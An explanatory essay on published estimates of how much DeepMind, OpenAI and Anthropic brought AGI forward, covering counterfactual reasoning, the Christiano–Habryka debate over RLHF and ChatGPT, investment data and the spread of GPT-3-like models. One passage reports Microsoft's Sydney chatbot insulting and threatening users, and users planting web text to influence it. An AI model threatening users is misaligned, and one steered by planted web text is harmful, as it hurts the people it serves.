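# Estimates of how much DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic shortened the time to AGI

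## What it means to say a lab brought AGI closer

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are three of the leading companies trying to build it, and all three have founders who warned that it could be dangerous. Critics say the companies have brought AGI closer, leaving less time to prepare for it. Published estimates of how much they shortened the time to AGI range from a few days to a decade.

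Most of these figures are informal guesses from comment threads on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites where many regulars worry about AI risk. The lowest, a few days, comes from Paul Christiano, who worked on language models at OpenAI. He prefaced it with "I would wildly guess" in a footnote to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). The highest is a decade, roughly a thousand times longer. Some of that gap reflects real disagreement about how AI progress works, but a good deal of it arises because the estimators are answering different questions.

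### The three labs

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when AI was "a very unfashionable area" (Hassabis, 2019, *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*). Their stated mission was to develop AGI and then use it on humanity's other problems. Safety was not its main emphasis, but the founders did think about it. By 2011 Legg ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen. TIME reported in 2023 that he led DeepMind's technical safety team for AGI and liked to raise the risks with job applicants to see how they reacted. According to a *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, a book about Hassabis and the company, he hoped to manage the danger by gathering the best AI developers on a single team, an idea that people sometimes compared to the Manhattan Project.

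OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs, Ilya Sutskever as research director and Greg Brockman as chief technology officer. Work began in early January 2016, according to Altman in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025). OpenAI (2015) said it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". It argued that when such AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. OpenAI thus took for granted that somebody would build such AI. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the press release on the day, including the hope that AI would spread as widely "as is possible safely", but the text now on OpenAI's site omits the word "safely".

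According to Longterm Wiki, seven people from OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Chris Olah, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that they thought AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions and were not confident it would go well. They also thought safety researchers needed to work on the most advanced models, because some dangers might appear only in systems near human level and some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic acknowledged that such research could speed up the deployment of the technology it was meant to make safe.

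DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all count here as safety-motivated labs, meaning AI companies whose founders gave the danger of advanced AI as a reason for starting them, though the label fits DeepMind least well. OpenAI was partly a reaction to DeepMind, and Anthropic was partly a reaction to OpenAI, so anyone estimating when AGI would arrive if DeepMind had never existed may have to assume that the other two wouldn't have existed either.

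### Language models, scaling and RLHF

Most of the argument concerns large language models, which are neural networks that learn from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. Predicting text well lets a model answer questions and complete computer programs, because the most likely text to follow a question is often its answer, and the most likely text to follow half a program is the other half. Anthropic describes GPT-3, which several of its founders built while at OpenAI, as arguably the first modern large language model. GPT-3 had over 173 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network.

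Scaling means improving a model by using more computing power, data and parameters. In the mid-2010s some of Anthropic's future founders noticed that larger systems were consistently more capable. The computing power going into the largest ones was then growing about tenfold a year. In 2019 several of them worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve as it grows and trains on more data. This matters for timelines because it means labs can make progress by spending more money. Whoever first persuades investors that a bigger model will be better may lead other people to do a great deal of work earlier than they otherwise would have.

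Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. In the usual version, people rate or compare a sample of answers, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The language model is then trained further to produce answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI counts its 2017 result on learning from human preferences among its foundational ones. The simplest alternative to RLHF is to train the model directly on good answers that people have written. Much of the dispute over ChatGPT is about how close such alternatives come to matching RLHF.

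### The timeline shift

A timeline is the time left until AGI arrives, or a forecast of it. A timeline shift is how much earlier AGI arrives because of some lab, model, release or person. For a lab:

timeline shift = (AGI date without the lab) − (AGI date with the lab)

If AGI arrives in 2032, and would have arrived in 2034 had the lab never existed, the shift is two years. A shift of zero means the lab made no difference to the date. A negative shift means the lab delayed AGI, which is conceivable for a company that draws talented people into safety work.

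Nobody can observe how much a lab shortened the time to AGI. AGI has not arrived, so even the date with the lab is still a forecast. The counterfactual date, when AGI would have arrived without the lab, will remain unobservable even after AGI arrives. Medical researchers face the same problem with drugs, and address it by treating some patients and leaving others untreated. No comparable untreated group exists for a lab's effect on AGI, even at the level of countries, because published results and products cross borders so quickly. Researchers can study narrower questions, such as how far the nearest rival lagged behind or how much investment followed a release, and must infer the effect on the date from those.

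A reported figure may also be an average. If someone thinks a lab is equally likely to have made no difference or to have brought AGI ten years closer, their estimate is five years "in expectation", although they do not think the lab brought it five years closer.

### Four choices behind every estimate

To turn the definition into a number, anyone making an estimate has to decide what to remove from history, who would have replaced it, which milestone to time, and what period to cover. Forum comments seldom state all four.

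The thing removed can be as small as one person's work or as large as a movement. Christiano's estimate of a few days is for his own part in RLHF and early language models. In an Effective Altruism Forum thread, *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs...*, one commenter made separate estimates for funding and staff at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, had given OpenAI $30 million and received a board seat. The commenter thought the money had sped up AGI by a "relatively tiny" amount, but guessed six months to three years for the people who worked at OpenAI out of effective altruist or longtermist motives (roughly, a wish to do the most good, or to protect the far future). Quoting either estimate as "the effect of the safety movement on OpenAI" leaves out whether it refers to the money or the people.

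An estimate also has to account for the replacement, meaning whoever would have done the same work later if the lab hadn't. A commenter under Christiano's post argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work on it must have been neutral. A reply in the thread said that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", which seems right. When there is a replacement, the shift is the extra time they would have taken, which is rarely zero. People disagree about how long that is. Some forum writers see a nearly unlimited supply of researchers and chips, and expect hardware to get cheaper until someone is bound to try training a huge model. Others think that very few people can do this work at the highest level, and that this is why the second-tier labs are far behind.

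Evidence about rivals usually concerns products, so it bears most directly on when the world would have had something like ChatGPT, rather than on when it would have AGI. *The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline*, a short piece of fiction on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a world without any of the three labs. Google Brain, Microsoft and a few Chinese companies do most of the AI work, investment starts late, and the public discovers language models only in the spring of 2025, about two and a half years after the real ChatGPT. Meanwhile chips keep improving. When companies in the story start spending billions on training in 2027, they buy 2027 hardware and mostly catch up with *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI research becomes fully automated in that year, so AGI is hardly delayed. The story isn't evidence, as its author admits ("none of this is evidence"), but it makes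 clear that the two milestones can move by very different amounts. Converting "this product came N months early" into "AGI will come M months early" therefore needs an argument of its own.

An estimate also depends on the period it covers, as Christiano's footnote shows. He guessed that he had sped up AI progress by "a few tenths of a percent" during 2017 to 2020. Three tenths of a percent of four years is a little over four days, which fits his "few days". The same speed-up sustained for ten years would give eleven days. The problem is worse for a company that still exists, because an estimate for its first year or two leaves out whatever it does afterwards.

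An estimate can depend heavily on what the estimator assumes would have replaced the lab. Suppose a fictional company called Northlab trains the first model of some new kind in January 2020, and AGI follows in January 2035. The estimator imagines that Northlab never existed and works out how much later AGI would have arrived. If Northlab's nearest rival would have trained a similar model eighteen months later, and everything after that would have run at the same pace, AGI arrives in July 2036 and the shift is eighteen months. If the estimator instead assumes that most of Northlab's researchers would have worked for the rival, and that the rival would therefore have been only three months late, the shift is three months. Two people who agree on everything Northlab did can thus differ by a factor of six because they disagree about what would have happened without it.

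### Why falling forecasts do not measure the shift

Forecasts of the time to AGI have shortened considerably since the three labs began, but the labs may not be responsible for the whole change. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls an 8,500-word post from 2016 defending the claim that advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. According to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, by the start of 2026 even long-standing sceptics such as Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun thought an AI that could replace a human worker was about ten years away.

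Forecasters can move their predicted date for AGI earlier because they learned something, even if the actual date hasn't changed. A doctor can likewise revise a due date after a scan without changing when the baby will come. Both the old and new forecasts are also about the world in which the labs exist. Estimating how much the labs brought AGI closer would require a forecast for a world without them.

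Changes in forecasts of AGI don't measure how much the labs sped it up or delayed it, as the swings of 2025 and 2026 show. At the start of 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, expected AGI in July 2031. A year later they expected it in November 2033, a shift of 28 months, even though the labs had been working hard to build it all year. 80,000 Hours attributes the change largely to what people had learned about reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Training on checkable problems in mathematics and coding had not made the models much better at messier tasks like booking a flight. More than two thirds of the improvement seemed to come from giving the models longer to think, and there were not enough chips to keep extending that time at the same pace. Then in February 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released strong new coding models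 on the same day, and experts began shortening their forecasts again.

The forecast date for AGI sometimes moves only because the forecaster has changed the forecasting model. The first *AI 2027* model left out the fact that improvements get harder to find as AI advances, and adding it moved the forecast one to two years later.

People who watch the same events can also revise their forecasts by very different amounts. Legg told TIME in 2023 that he still gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, a prediction he had made more than two decades earlier, before any of the three labs existed. That same year, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks who had once thought that forecast crazy, changed their minds and expected human-level AI within five to twenty years. These forecasts reflect how surprised each man was. If we treated them as measurements of the labs'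 effect, Legg's unchanged forecast would imply that the labs had no effect, while Hinton's revised one would imply an enormous effect.

Some events are difficult to assess because they can change both forecasts and the actual date of AGI. ChatGPT's release changed forecasts by showing many people that language models were more advanced than they had thought. It also attracted money and researchers, which may have changed the date. An estimate of how much the release shifted the date should include only the effect of money and researchers that would not have come otherwise.

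## RLHF and the release of ChatGPT: estimates from days to sixteen weeks

The smallest published estimates are for RLHF and for ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI trained with it and released on 30 November 2022. Most come from an early 2023 argument in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post Paul Christiano wrote to defend his work at OpenAI, where he helped invent RLHF. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought this work had sped up AI much more than Christiano thought. They first disagreed about whether ChatGPT accounted for $10 billion of extra investment in AI. They eventually more or less agreed on that figure, but Habryka's estimate in weeks was still four to eight times Christiano's.

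### Christiano's estimate of his own work

Christiano argued in the post that RLHF made little difference to AI companies' revenue at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He thought it would matter more later, but that by then other people would almost certainly have developed it. More generally, he expected safety researchers to have little effect on the field's pace, because they were a small part of it and weren't trying to speed it up. Readers interpreted the post so differently that, long afterwards, he added a footnote with numbers.

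Besides the estimates of a few tenths of a percent and a few days, the footnote contains a guess that he was among the hundred people who had sped up AI the most, but not among the top ten. That fits the percentage, because if a hundred people each added 0.3%, they added 30% together, and most of the progress came from everyone else and from better chips.

Several other people at OpenAI worked on RLHF. Dario Amodei, then Christiano's manager, persuaded him to use real human ratings from the start instead of simulated ones. Geoffrey Irving built up the team that applied RLHF to language models, and Ryan Lowe led the effort to put it into products. Without Christiano, they would presumably have continued more slowly. An estimate that Christiano shortened the time to AGI by a few days is therefore compatible with a much larger estimate for RLHF itself, or for ChatGPT.

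### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

Habryka first claimed that ChatGPT alone had the same effect as about $10 billion of additional investment in AI research, because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. Christiano called this "totally unreasonable". He doubted that ChatGPT's reception had added $10 billion even to OpenAI's valuation, since investors were also paying for GPT-4, the image generator DALL-E and the programming model Codex. Habryka answered that he had meant investment across the whole industry, mainly money that Google would redirect internally.

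Christiano then asked how much would be invested in AI in 2023. Habryka guessed $200–500 billion, with about $100 billion going to startups and other new organisations and $100–400 billion spent inside companies like Google and Microsoft. This resolved most of their disagreement about money, since $10 billion is only 2–5% of that total. Christiano said he was "probably happy to agree" to the $10 billion figure.

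He guessed that 2–5% more investment would bring AGI one to two weeks closer, or less than a week closer if the increase lasted only a year. He said the answer depended on how fast investment was already growing, how quickly returns diminish and how much progress relies on skilled people, but he didn't show a calculation. He guessed that releasing ChatGPT brought AGI one to four weeks closer in total, including effects other than investment.

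We can check his conversion roughly. Suppose investment grows by a fraction g every year, and the release of ChatGPT makes it higher by a fraction x at every later date. Investment then reaches any given level earlier by

ln(1 + x) / ln(1 + g) years.

A reasonable stand-in for g is the growth in the big cloud companies' spending on buildings and equipment, which has been 70% a year since GPT-4's release, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*. At that rate, 2% more investment brings spending forward by two weeks, and 5% more by five weeks. Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks is about half of this, which seems reasonable if money is only one of the things holding back progress. If investment grew by only 25% a year, though, the same 2–5% would bring spending forward by five to eleven weeks.

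Habryka accepted the 2–5% but estimated eight to sixteen weeks. He thought this $10 billion would hasten AGI three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, because a good part of it would go to people trying to build AGI directly. He based the multiplier on an older guess, which he described as random, that a dollar spent on AI applications hastens AGI a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AGI research. He then allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, and for the extra money attracting more investment.

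Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks, with a midpoint of about six. The midpoint of Habryka's range is twelve weeks, so the multiplier accounts for about half of his figure. The other five or six weeks have to come from the race and from follow-on investment. Habryka gave no probability for the extreme case. If the extreme case accounts for the whole remainder, it would have to bring AGI forward by about a year at a 10% probability, or by about two years at 5%.

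An effect that large isn't impossible, but the race could also delay AGI. One commenter in the thread pointed out that big companies often lobby for regulations that they can afford and their smaller competitors can't. Microsoft and Google might therefore support rules that slowed everyone down, and so might a public alarmed by repeated AI breakthroughs. If the race has some chance of delaying AGI, the average speedup is smaller.

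The multiplier also depends on what counts as AI investment. Habryka started with a broad total, much of which had little to do with AGI, and used the multiplier to correct for that. Counting only money aimed at AGI would give a smaller total and a larger percentage, and applying the multiplier as well would make the same correction twice. His factor of three to five has the same effect as comparing the $10 billion with a total of between $40 billion and $167 billion.

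### What made ChatGPT succeed

Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, or at least four to eight weeks on his figures. He regarded RLHF as practically the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano replied that OpenAI had also improved the underlying model considerably, from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5. He thought it mattered more that anyone could easily try ChatGPT and that OpenAI had trained it to talk with ordinary users, after offering earlier models mainly to software developers. Most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become until ChatGPT came out. He believed that OpenAI would have got a very similar reaction by training the chatbot on examples of good dialogue instead of using RLHF.

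Two of OpenAI's models for developers, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, allow a fairly direct comparison of RLHF with training by imitation. Both started from GPT-3.5, but OpenAI trained the first to imitate good answers and the second with RLHF. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons in which the RLHF version was only modestly better. A commenter who had used the models most days for a year noticed a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to 002, and a much less clear one from 002 to 003.

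A commenter called Ajeya thought people were excited about ChatGPT because its interface was free and easy to use. She guessed that a chatbot made with cruder methods would have seemed just as cool to a journalist or an investor. Another commenter, Matthew, replied that he had run some small Turing tests on 002 and found its conversation unimpressive, but that ChatGPT struck him as qualitatively better on the day it came out.

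The comparison between 002 and 003 has two weaknesses. First, both models were trained using human ratings, since OpenAI trained 002 on the outputs its reviewers had rated highest. Some commenters counted that as a simple kind of reinforcement learning, so the comparison is between RLHF and a similar method. Second, the comparison covers typical answers, while a company deciding whether to launch a chatbot has to worry about the worst ones. Habryka thought RLHF gave developers much finer control over the worst answers, and he considered controversial remarks the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano thought the biggest problem with those chatbots was that they ran on far weaker models.

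In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine that called itself Sydney and insulted and threatened some of its users. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, guessed that Microsoft had been in a hurry and had trained it on sample dialogues without RLHF. Habryka thought this supported his side of the argument. He wrote that Sydney was an example of what the next best method produced, and that the result was "economically unviable". He predicted that Microsoft would have to fix it with RLHF. Microsoft later confirmed that Sydney was an early version of GPT-4. This helps his case somewhat, since a stronger model than ChatGPT's had made a worse product.

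Sydney also differed from ChatGPT in other ways, however. It read live search results, and users were deliberately putting text on the web to influence it, as Gwern pointed out. It also kept repeating itself. Another commenter noted that neither text-davinci-002 nor LaMDA, Google's chatbot of early 2022, had that problem, although neither used RLHF. This suggests that Microsoft had done the training badly. Habryka agreed that poor data was a plausible explanation, but he remained sceptical and offered to bet that if Microsoft relied on more training of the same kind, Sydney would still go wrong far more catastrophically than ChatGPT.

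The episode is good evidence that a rushed attempt to do without RLHF can fail, but much weaker evidence about what OpenAI could have achieved with good dialogues and several months to prepare. In the footnote he added long after the original post, Christiano still thought people overestimated how much RLHF changed a model's behaviour compared with the alternatives.

ChatGPT's growth was the other new piece of evidence. On 1 February 2023 Reuters reported a UBS estimate that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users two months after its launch, faster than any consumer application before it. Habryka had thought such success possible but hadn't expected anything so extreme, and he raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50%. That would increase his eight to sixteen weeks to twelve to twenty-four, though he didn't restate the figure himself. The growth is better evidence of how successful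 ChatGPT was than of how much RLHF contributed, because a free and convenient interface would also attract users quickly.

### Who would have built it instead

Christiano was sure that somebody would eventually have developed RLHF. His team had worked on it before it was worth much commercially, and he expected that others would have done so once it was. He credited ChatGPT to a team under John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. The host of the podcast interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* also said that Schulman led ChatGPT's creation. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models because of GPT-3's success. Christiano thought Schulman would have come up with RLHF, or something equally good, on his own.

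Habryka found the example unconvincing because Schulman also cared about safety. He thought Schulman wouldn't have worked on RLHF if Christiano had argued forcefully that it would remove an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this, since Schulman liked to make useful things. An RLHF team at a company with no connection to Christiano would have impressed Habryka more. Anthropic was the only other company focused on advancing AI that he knew had set up its own RLHF system, and its work on a chatbot may have hurried ChatGPT's release. He left it out because many of the same people had worked at OpenAI. DeepMind would have been an awkward example too, as Irving had moved there after starting OpenAI's language-model team.

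He also argued that if RLHF had been an obvious next step, another company would have taken it in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The gap was almost two and a half years, which makes his point stronger. It's hard to believe that a competitor was only days behind when none had launched anything comparable in that time. Still, companies may have left RLHF alone because it wasn't yet worth much to them. If so, their inactivity before ChatGPT is weak evidence of how fast they would have moved once better models made RLHF profitable.

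The same question applies to the $10 billion. Christiano suggested asking how many dollars ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. He thought the public would have discovered how capable language models were even without ChatGPT, probably by the time OpenAI released GPT-4. In that case, much of the money that followed ChatGPT would have come a little later anyway.

### Whether the credit adds up

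Christiano's broader objection was that Habryka's method gave out too much credit. Investment in AI had also been affected by, among other things, the existence of OpenAI, Microsoft's willingness to fund it, Google's early decision not to scale up its language models, and the surprising success of the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models. Christiano wrote that all the causes together had to add up to 100% of the variance in investment, "not 100000%", and they would add up to far more than 100% if each deserved as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT.

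Habryka tried to show that his figure of $10 billion for ChatGPT was consistent with total AI investment of $200–500 billion. He guessed that investment might vary by about 50% from year to year, and that half of this variation depended on how well particular products did. Product success would then account for a quarter of the total, or $50–125 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8–20% of that. He thought this was about right for by far the biggest AI product in years, and that even 40% wouldn't be crazy.

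Christiano then corrected his own objection in Habryka's favour. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely a quantity varies. The variances of independent causes add up to the total variance, but the sizes of their effects don't add up in the same way. If AI investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each shift it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². If we treat Habryka's $50–125 billion as a standard deviation, ChatGPT accounts for between 0.6% and 4% of the variance. That leaves most of the variance for other causes, including GPT-3, which Habryka believed had increased investment more than ChatGPT had. Habryka conceded that he too had been thinking about the mathematics "a bit wrong".

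Another commenter pointed out that individual credit can add up to more than the total effect even without any randomness. If two people start a company that neither would have started alone, each is responsible for the company's whole effect, so their individual effects add up to twice that amount. Similarly, ChatGPT's $10 billion might have required both OpenAI's chatbot and Google executives who were willing to respond to it.

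Christiano's objection therefore doesn't rule out $10 billion, but it shows that these estimates shouldn't be added together, because the weeks attributed to RLHF are already counted in ChatGPT's total, and ChatGPT's in OpenAI's. The objection reflected a more general disagreement with Habryka, which Christiano described as persistent. He tended to think that fundamentals drove technology, while Habryka thought more depended on chance and particular decisions.

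### AI investment since 2023

Habryka had to guess at investment for 2023 when the year had barely begun, but figures are now available. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), adds up mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes, private investment and public offerings, but leaves out what large companies spend on their own projects. The nearest available measure of that spending is capital expenditure (spending on buildings and equipment) by the "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest cloud-computing businesses. The investment firm Vanguard gives yearly totals in *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, though these also include spending on things like warehouses.

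| Year | AI deals, $ billion (Stanford HAI) | Hyperscalers' capital expenditure, $ billion (Vanguard) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 361 | 131 |
| 2022 | 253 | 159 |
| 2023 | 201 | 154 |
| 2024 | 253 | 241 |
| 2025 | 582 | 416 |
| 2026 | – | 777 |

Habryka's guess for 2023 investment was good. He estimated that about $100 billion went into startups and new organisations, and Stanford HAI recorded $104 billion of private investment. Adding the hyperscalers' $154 billion of capital expenditure gives $258 billion, which is in the lower half of his range. This total is approximate because startups pay much of what they raise to the hyperscalers to rent computing power, and not all of the capital expenditure was for AI. Ten billion dollars is about 4% of the total, which is within Christiano's range of 2–5%, and his conversion gives close to two weeks.

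One commenter thought Habryka's total was much too high. He argued that if four big companies each invested $50 billion in AI and spent a third of it on salaries of $300,000, each would have to employ about 55,000 people on AI, out of a total workforce of around 100,000 to 200,000. He suggested $50 billion for the major companies combined. Adding $100 billion for startups would bring the total to $150 billion and raise ChatGPT's share to 7%, which Christiano's conversion would turn into an estimate of nearly three weeks. The choice of total affects the estimate less than the multiplier does.

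The figures also lend some support to the multiplier. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $23 billion on computing power in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, while AI deals that year totaled $582 billion. Only a small part of what people call AI investment goes directly into building the most advanced models, so a dollar of that part plausibly has several times the effect of the average dollar. We can't tell from the figures whether the right factor is three, five or something else.

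Investment didn't jump in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Deals fell by a fifth and the hyperscalers' capital expenditure fell slightly. ChatGPT could still have added $10 billion that year by making the fall smaller, but an effect of that size would be invisible in totals that move by tens of billions for other reasons. The boom came later. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives over $210 billion of capital expenditure by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, and puts their plans for the full year at $720–740 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the total for five companies could reach $828 billion.

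Because of this growth, it matters much more whether ChatGPT's effect lasted. At their late-2026 pace, the four companies in Fitzgerald's count spend $10 billion in four to five days. If ChatGPT contributed a one-time $10 billion, it can hardly have moved AGI by more than a few days, which agrees with Christiano's "less than a week" for a one-year increase. If ChatGPT instead made spending 2–5% higher in every later year, it added $16–39 billion to the hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2026. The estimates of several weeks depend on a lasting effect like this.

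Christiano's suggestion that GPT-4 would have woken people up instead allows another estimate of the lasting effect. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have come out on the same day without ChatGPT and set off the same boom, spending would have run fifteen weeks late. At 70% growth a year, that would mean ChatGPT made spending about 16% higher at any given date, several times the 2–5% that Habryka and Christiano had been discussing.

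For Habryka's estimate of eight to sixteen weeks to be right, at least half of the fifteen-week delay would then have to remain when AGI arrived. For Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks, about a quarter at most would remain. Christiano expected the world to make up most of any such delay, because people who had underestimated AI for longer would later invest in it faster.

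## GPT-3: from "a handful of years" to a measured six months

ChatGPT ran on an improved version of GPT-3, so OpenAI's effect on the date of AGI depends partly on how soon someone else would have built a similar model. OpenAI published GPT-3 on 28 May 2020. It had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and ten times as many as Microsoft's Turing-NLG, the largest comparable model until then. GPT-3 contained few new ideas. OpenAI had made a 2018 design much bigger, at a cost Google or Microsoft could easily have afforded.

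People soon began arguing about why no rival had built GPT-3 first, and how long one would have taken. In August 2020 a commenter on LessWrong put OpenAI's lead at "at best a handful of years". In *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022), Ben Cottier estimated that knowing about GPT-3 had sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on scaling language models by six months. Cottier's estimate is based on far more research than the forum guesses, but it is narrower in scope.

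### Why nobody else had built it

Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) is named after the idea that intelligence comes from simple networks trained at enormous scale, so that a lab could get to AGI mainly by making its models bigger. Gwern thought OpenAI's rivals Google and DeepMind had the hardware, money and people to build GPT-3, but lacked the will because they didn't believe in the scaling hypothesis.

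Google Brain, then Google's own AI research group, preferred work that it could soon use in products like Google Translate. DeepMind expected to reach AGI by working out the brain's components one by one, which Gwern thought might take another decade or two. It would spend heavily on a method that had already solved a hard problem, as it did with its game-playing programs AlphaZero and AlphaStar. But Google funded DeepMind, so DeepMind had no need to gamble on a giant language model. OpenAI had less money and fewer people, and could hardly have beaten DeepMind using the same methods, so it had little to lose by betting on scale.

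Gwern also argued from history. The deep-learning boom began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network that a graduate student trained on two gaming graphics cards in a computer costing perhaps $1,500. Plenty of richer organisations could have trained such a network years earlier and gained an obvious advantage, but they didn't. Gwern's rule of thumb was that such an attempt needs a certain amount of resources multiplied by fanaticism. Because fanatics are rare, the world may have to wait until the resources cost almost nothing.

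In the LessWrong thread about whether OpenAI was making AI more dangerous, one commenter doubted that OpenAI's absence would have slowed the field for long, because models had been growing without OpenAI and training hardware was getting cheaper. Another objected that if Gwern was right about OpenAI's rivals, much larger models would probably not have appeared for years.

The reply was that companies only had to notice that bigger models worked better, even if they didn't believe in the scaling hypothesis. Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters more or less as an afterthought, and Microsoft seemed to have trained Turing-NLG mainly to test some software. A company can justify spending less than $5 million on a better product without expecting it to lead to AGI, and it will spend more as the market grows. OpenAI could make one big leap because it saw scale as the key to intelligence,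 while the others would get there one paper at a time. The commenter guessed that the difference was a "handful of years", but gave no calculation.

Gwern answered that a handful of years would decide who reached AGI first, and was a large part of the time that many people now expected to remain before it. The reply conceded the point about timelines, but held that a gap such as OpenAI succeeding in 2024 instead of somebody else in 2026 was still too short to make much difference to safety research. By then the two sides mostly disagreed about whether a couple of years matters.

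Taken literally, Gwern's comparison with AlexNet implies too long a wait for GPT-3. *The Scaling Hypothesis* puts GPT-3's training cost at about $5 million and cites an estimate that the cost of a given level of performance halves every 16 months. At that rate, it would take more than fifteen years for a GPT-3 to cost as little as AlexNet's computer. But by 2020 companies were already spending far more than a student could. That January, Google published a chatbot called Meena, trained with about a third as much computing power as GPT-3. GPT-3 was a bigger leap in parameters than in computing power, which favours the commenter who thought the field was already heading that way.

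Other people worried that rivals would respond too quickly. In *Are we in an AI overhang?* (July 2020), Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher in London, forecast that GPT-3 would trigger projects a hundred times larger at companies like Google and Facebook, on "timelines measured in months". By an overhang he meant that people had long been able to build far more powerful systems and hadn't realised it. Nine months later he wrote that reality had "substantially undershot my fears". He still saw a substantial chance of a model ten times larger within 18 months, but thought one a hundred times larger very unlikely. He had assumed that his alarm was fairly typical, but he was the only person he knew who had dropped everything to work on AI safety. He also found people with large budgets much harder to persuade than he had expected. His experience supports Gwern's view that companies need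 more than an obvious opportunity before they'll spend that much.

### The models that followed

Cottier counted a model as "GPT-3-like" if it was dense (it used all its parameters on every piece of text) and its developers had used at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train it to predict text. Training GPT-3 took about three times that many. *Background for "Understanding the diffusion of large language models"*, an earlier post in his series, concedes that this is a flawed measure of ability, because a developer can waste any amount of computing power. He found nine such models between GPT-3 and Meta's OPT-175B, and two others soon after OPT-175B.

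| Published | Model | Developer | Parameters, billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | HyperCLOVA | Naver | 204 |
| August 2021 | Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | 178 |
| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 |
| October 2021 | Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | 245 |
| December 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind | 280 |
| December 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory | 260 |
| January 2022 | LaMDA | Google | 137 |
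| March 2022 | Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 |
| April 2022 | PaLM | Google | 540 |
| May 2022 | OPT-175B | Meta | 175 |
| July 2022 | BLOOM | BigScience | 176 |
| August 2022 | GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI | 130 |

LaMDA, Chinchilla and GLM-130B had fewer parameters than GPT-3 but took at least as much computing power to train. Huawei's PanGu-α, published in April 2021, had 200 billion parameters, but its developers trained it too little for its size and Cottier didn't consider it comparable. Other models may have gone unpublished. One commenter guessed that Anthropic had privately matched GPT-3 by mid-2021, though Anthropic employed many of the people who had built GPT-3.

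OPT-175B was an open attempt to copy GPT-3. Most of the other developers changed something, such as the language or the training method, presumably because a novel result attracts more attention than a copy. The dates suggest that they too were mostly responding to GPT-3. Nobody published a comparable model for a year, although that was more than enough time to make one, since Meta needed only 78 days to produce OPT-175B, including 33 days of training. If several companies had already made substantial progress on such a model by May 2020, at least one would probably have published it by the end of that year.

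DeepMind and Google had relevant work under way before GPT-3. Geoffrey Irving told Cottier that people who later worked on Gopher had started scaling up language models soon after he joined DeepMind from OpenAI in October 2019. They wanted the models for safety research. Irving added that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". At Google, LaMDA continued the work on Meena. We can't tell from these projects how large the models would have become without GPT-3.

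Gopher also shows that publication dates can mislead. On 26 October 2020 Gwern noted in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that no other dense model had come near GPT-3's size, or even passed Turing-NLG's 17 billion parameters. DeepMind started training Gopher within weeks, finished in December, and kept it unpublished for a year. To outsiders, DeepMind seemed about eighteen months behind OpenAI, but it had a better model than GPT-3 seven months after reading OpenAI's paper.

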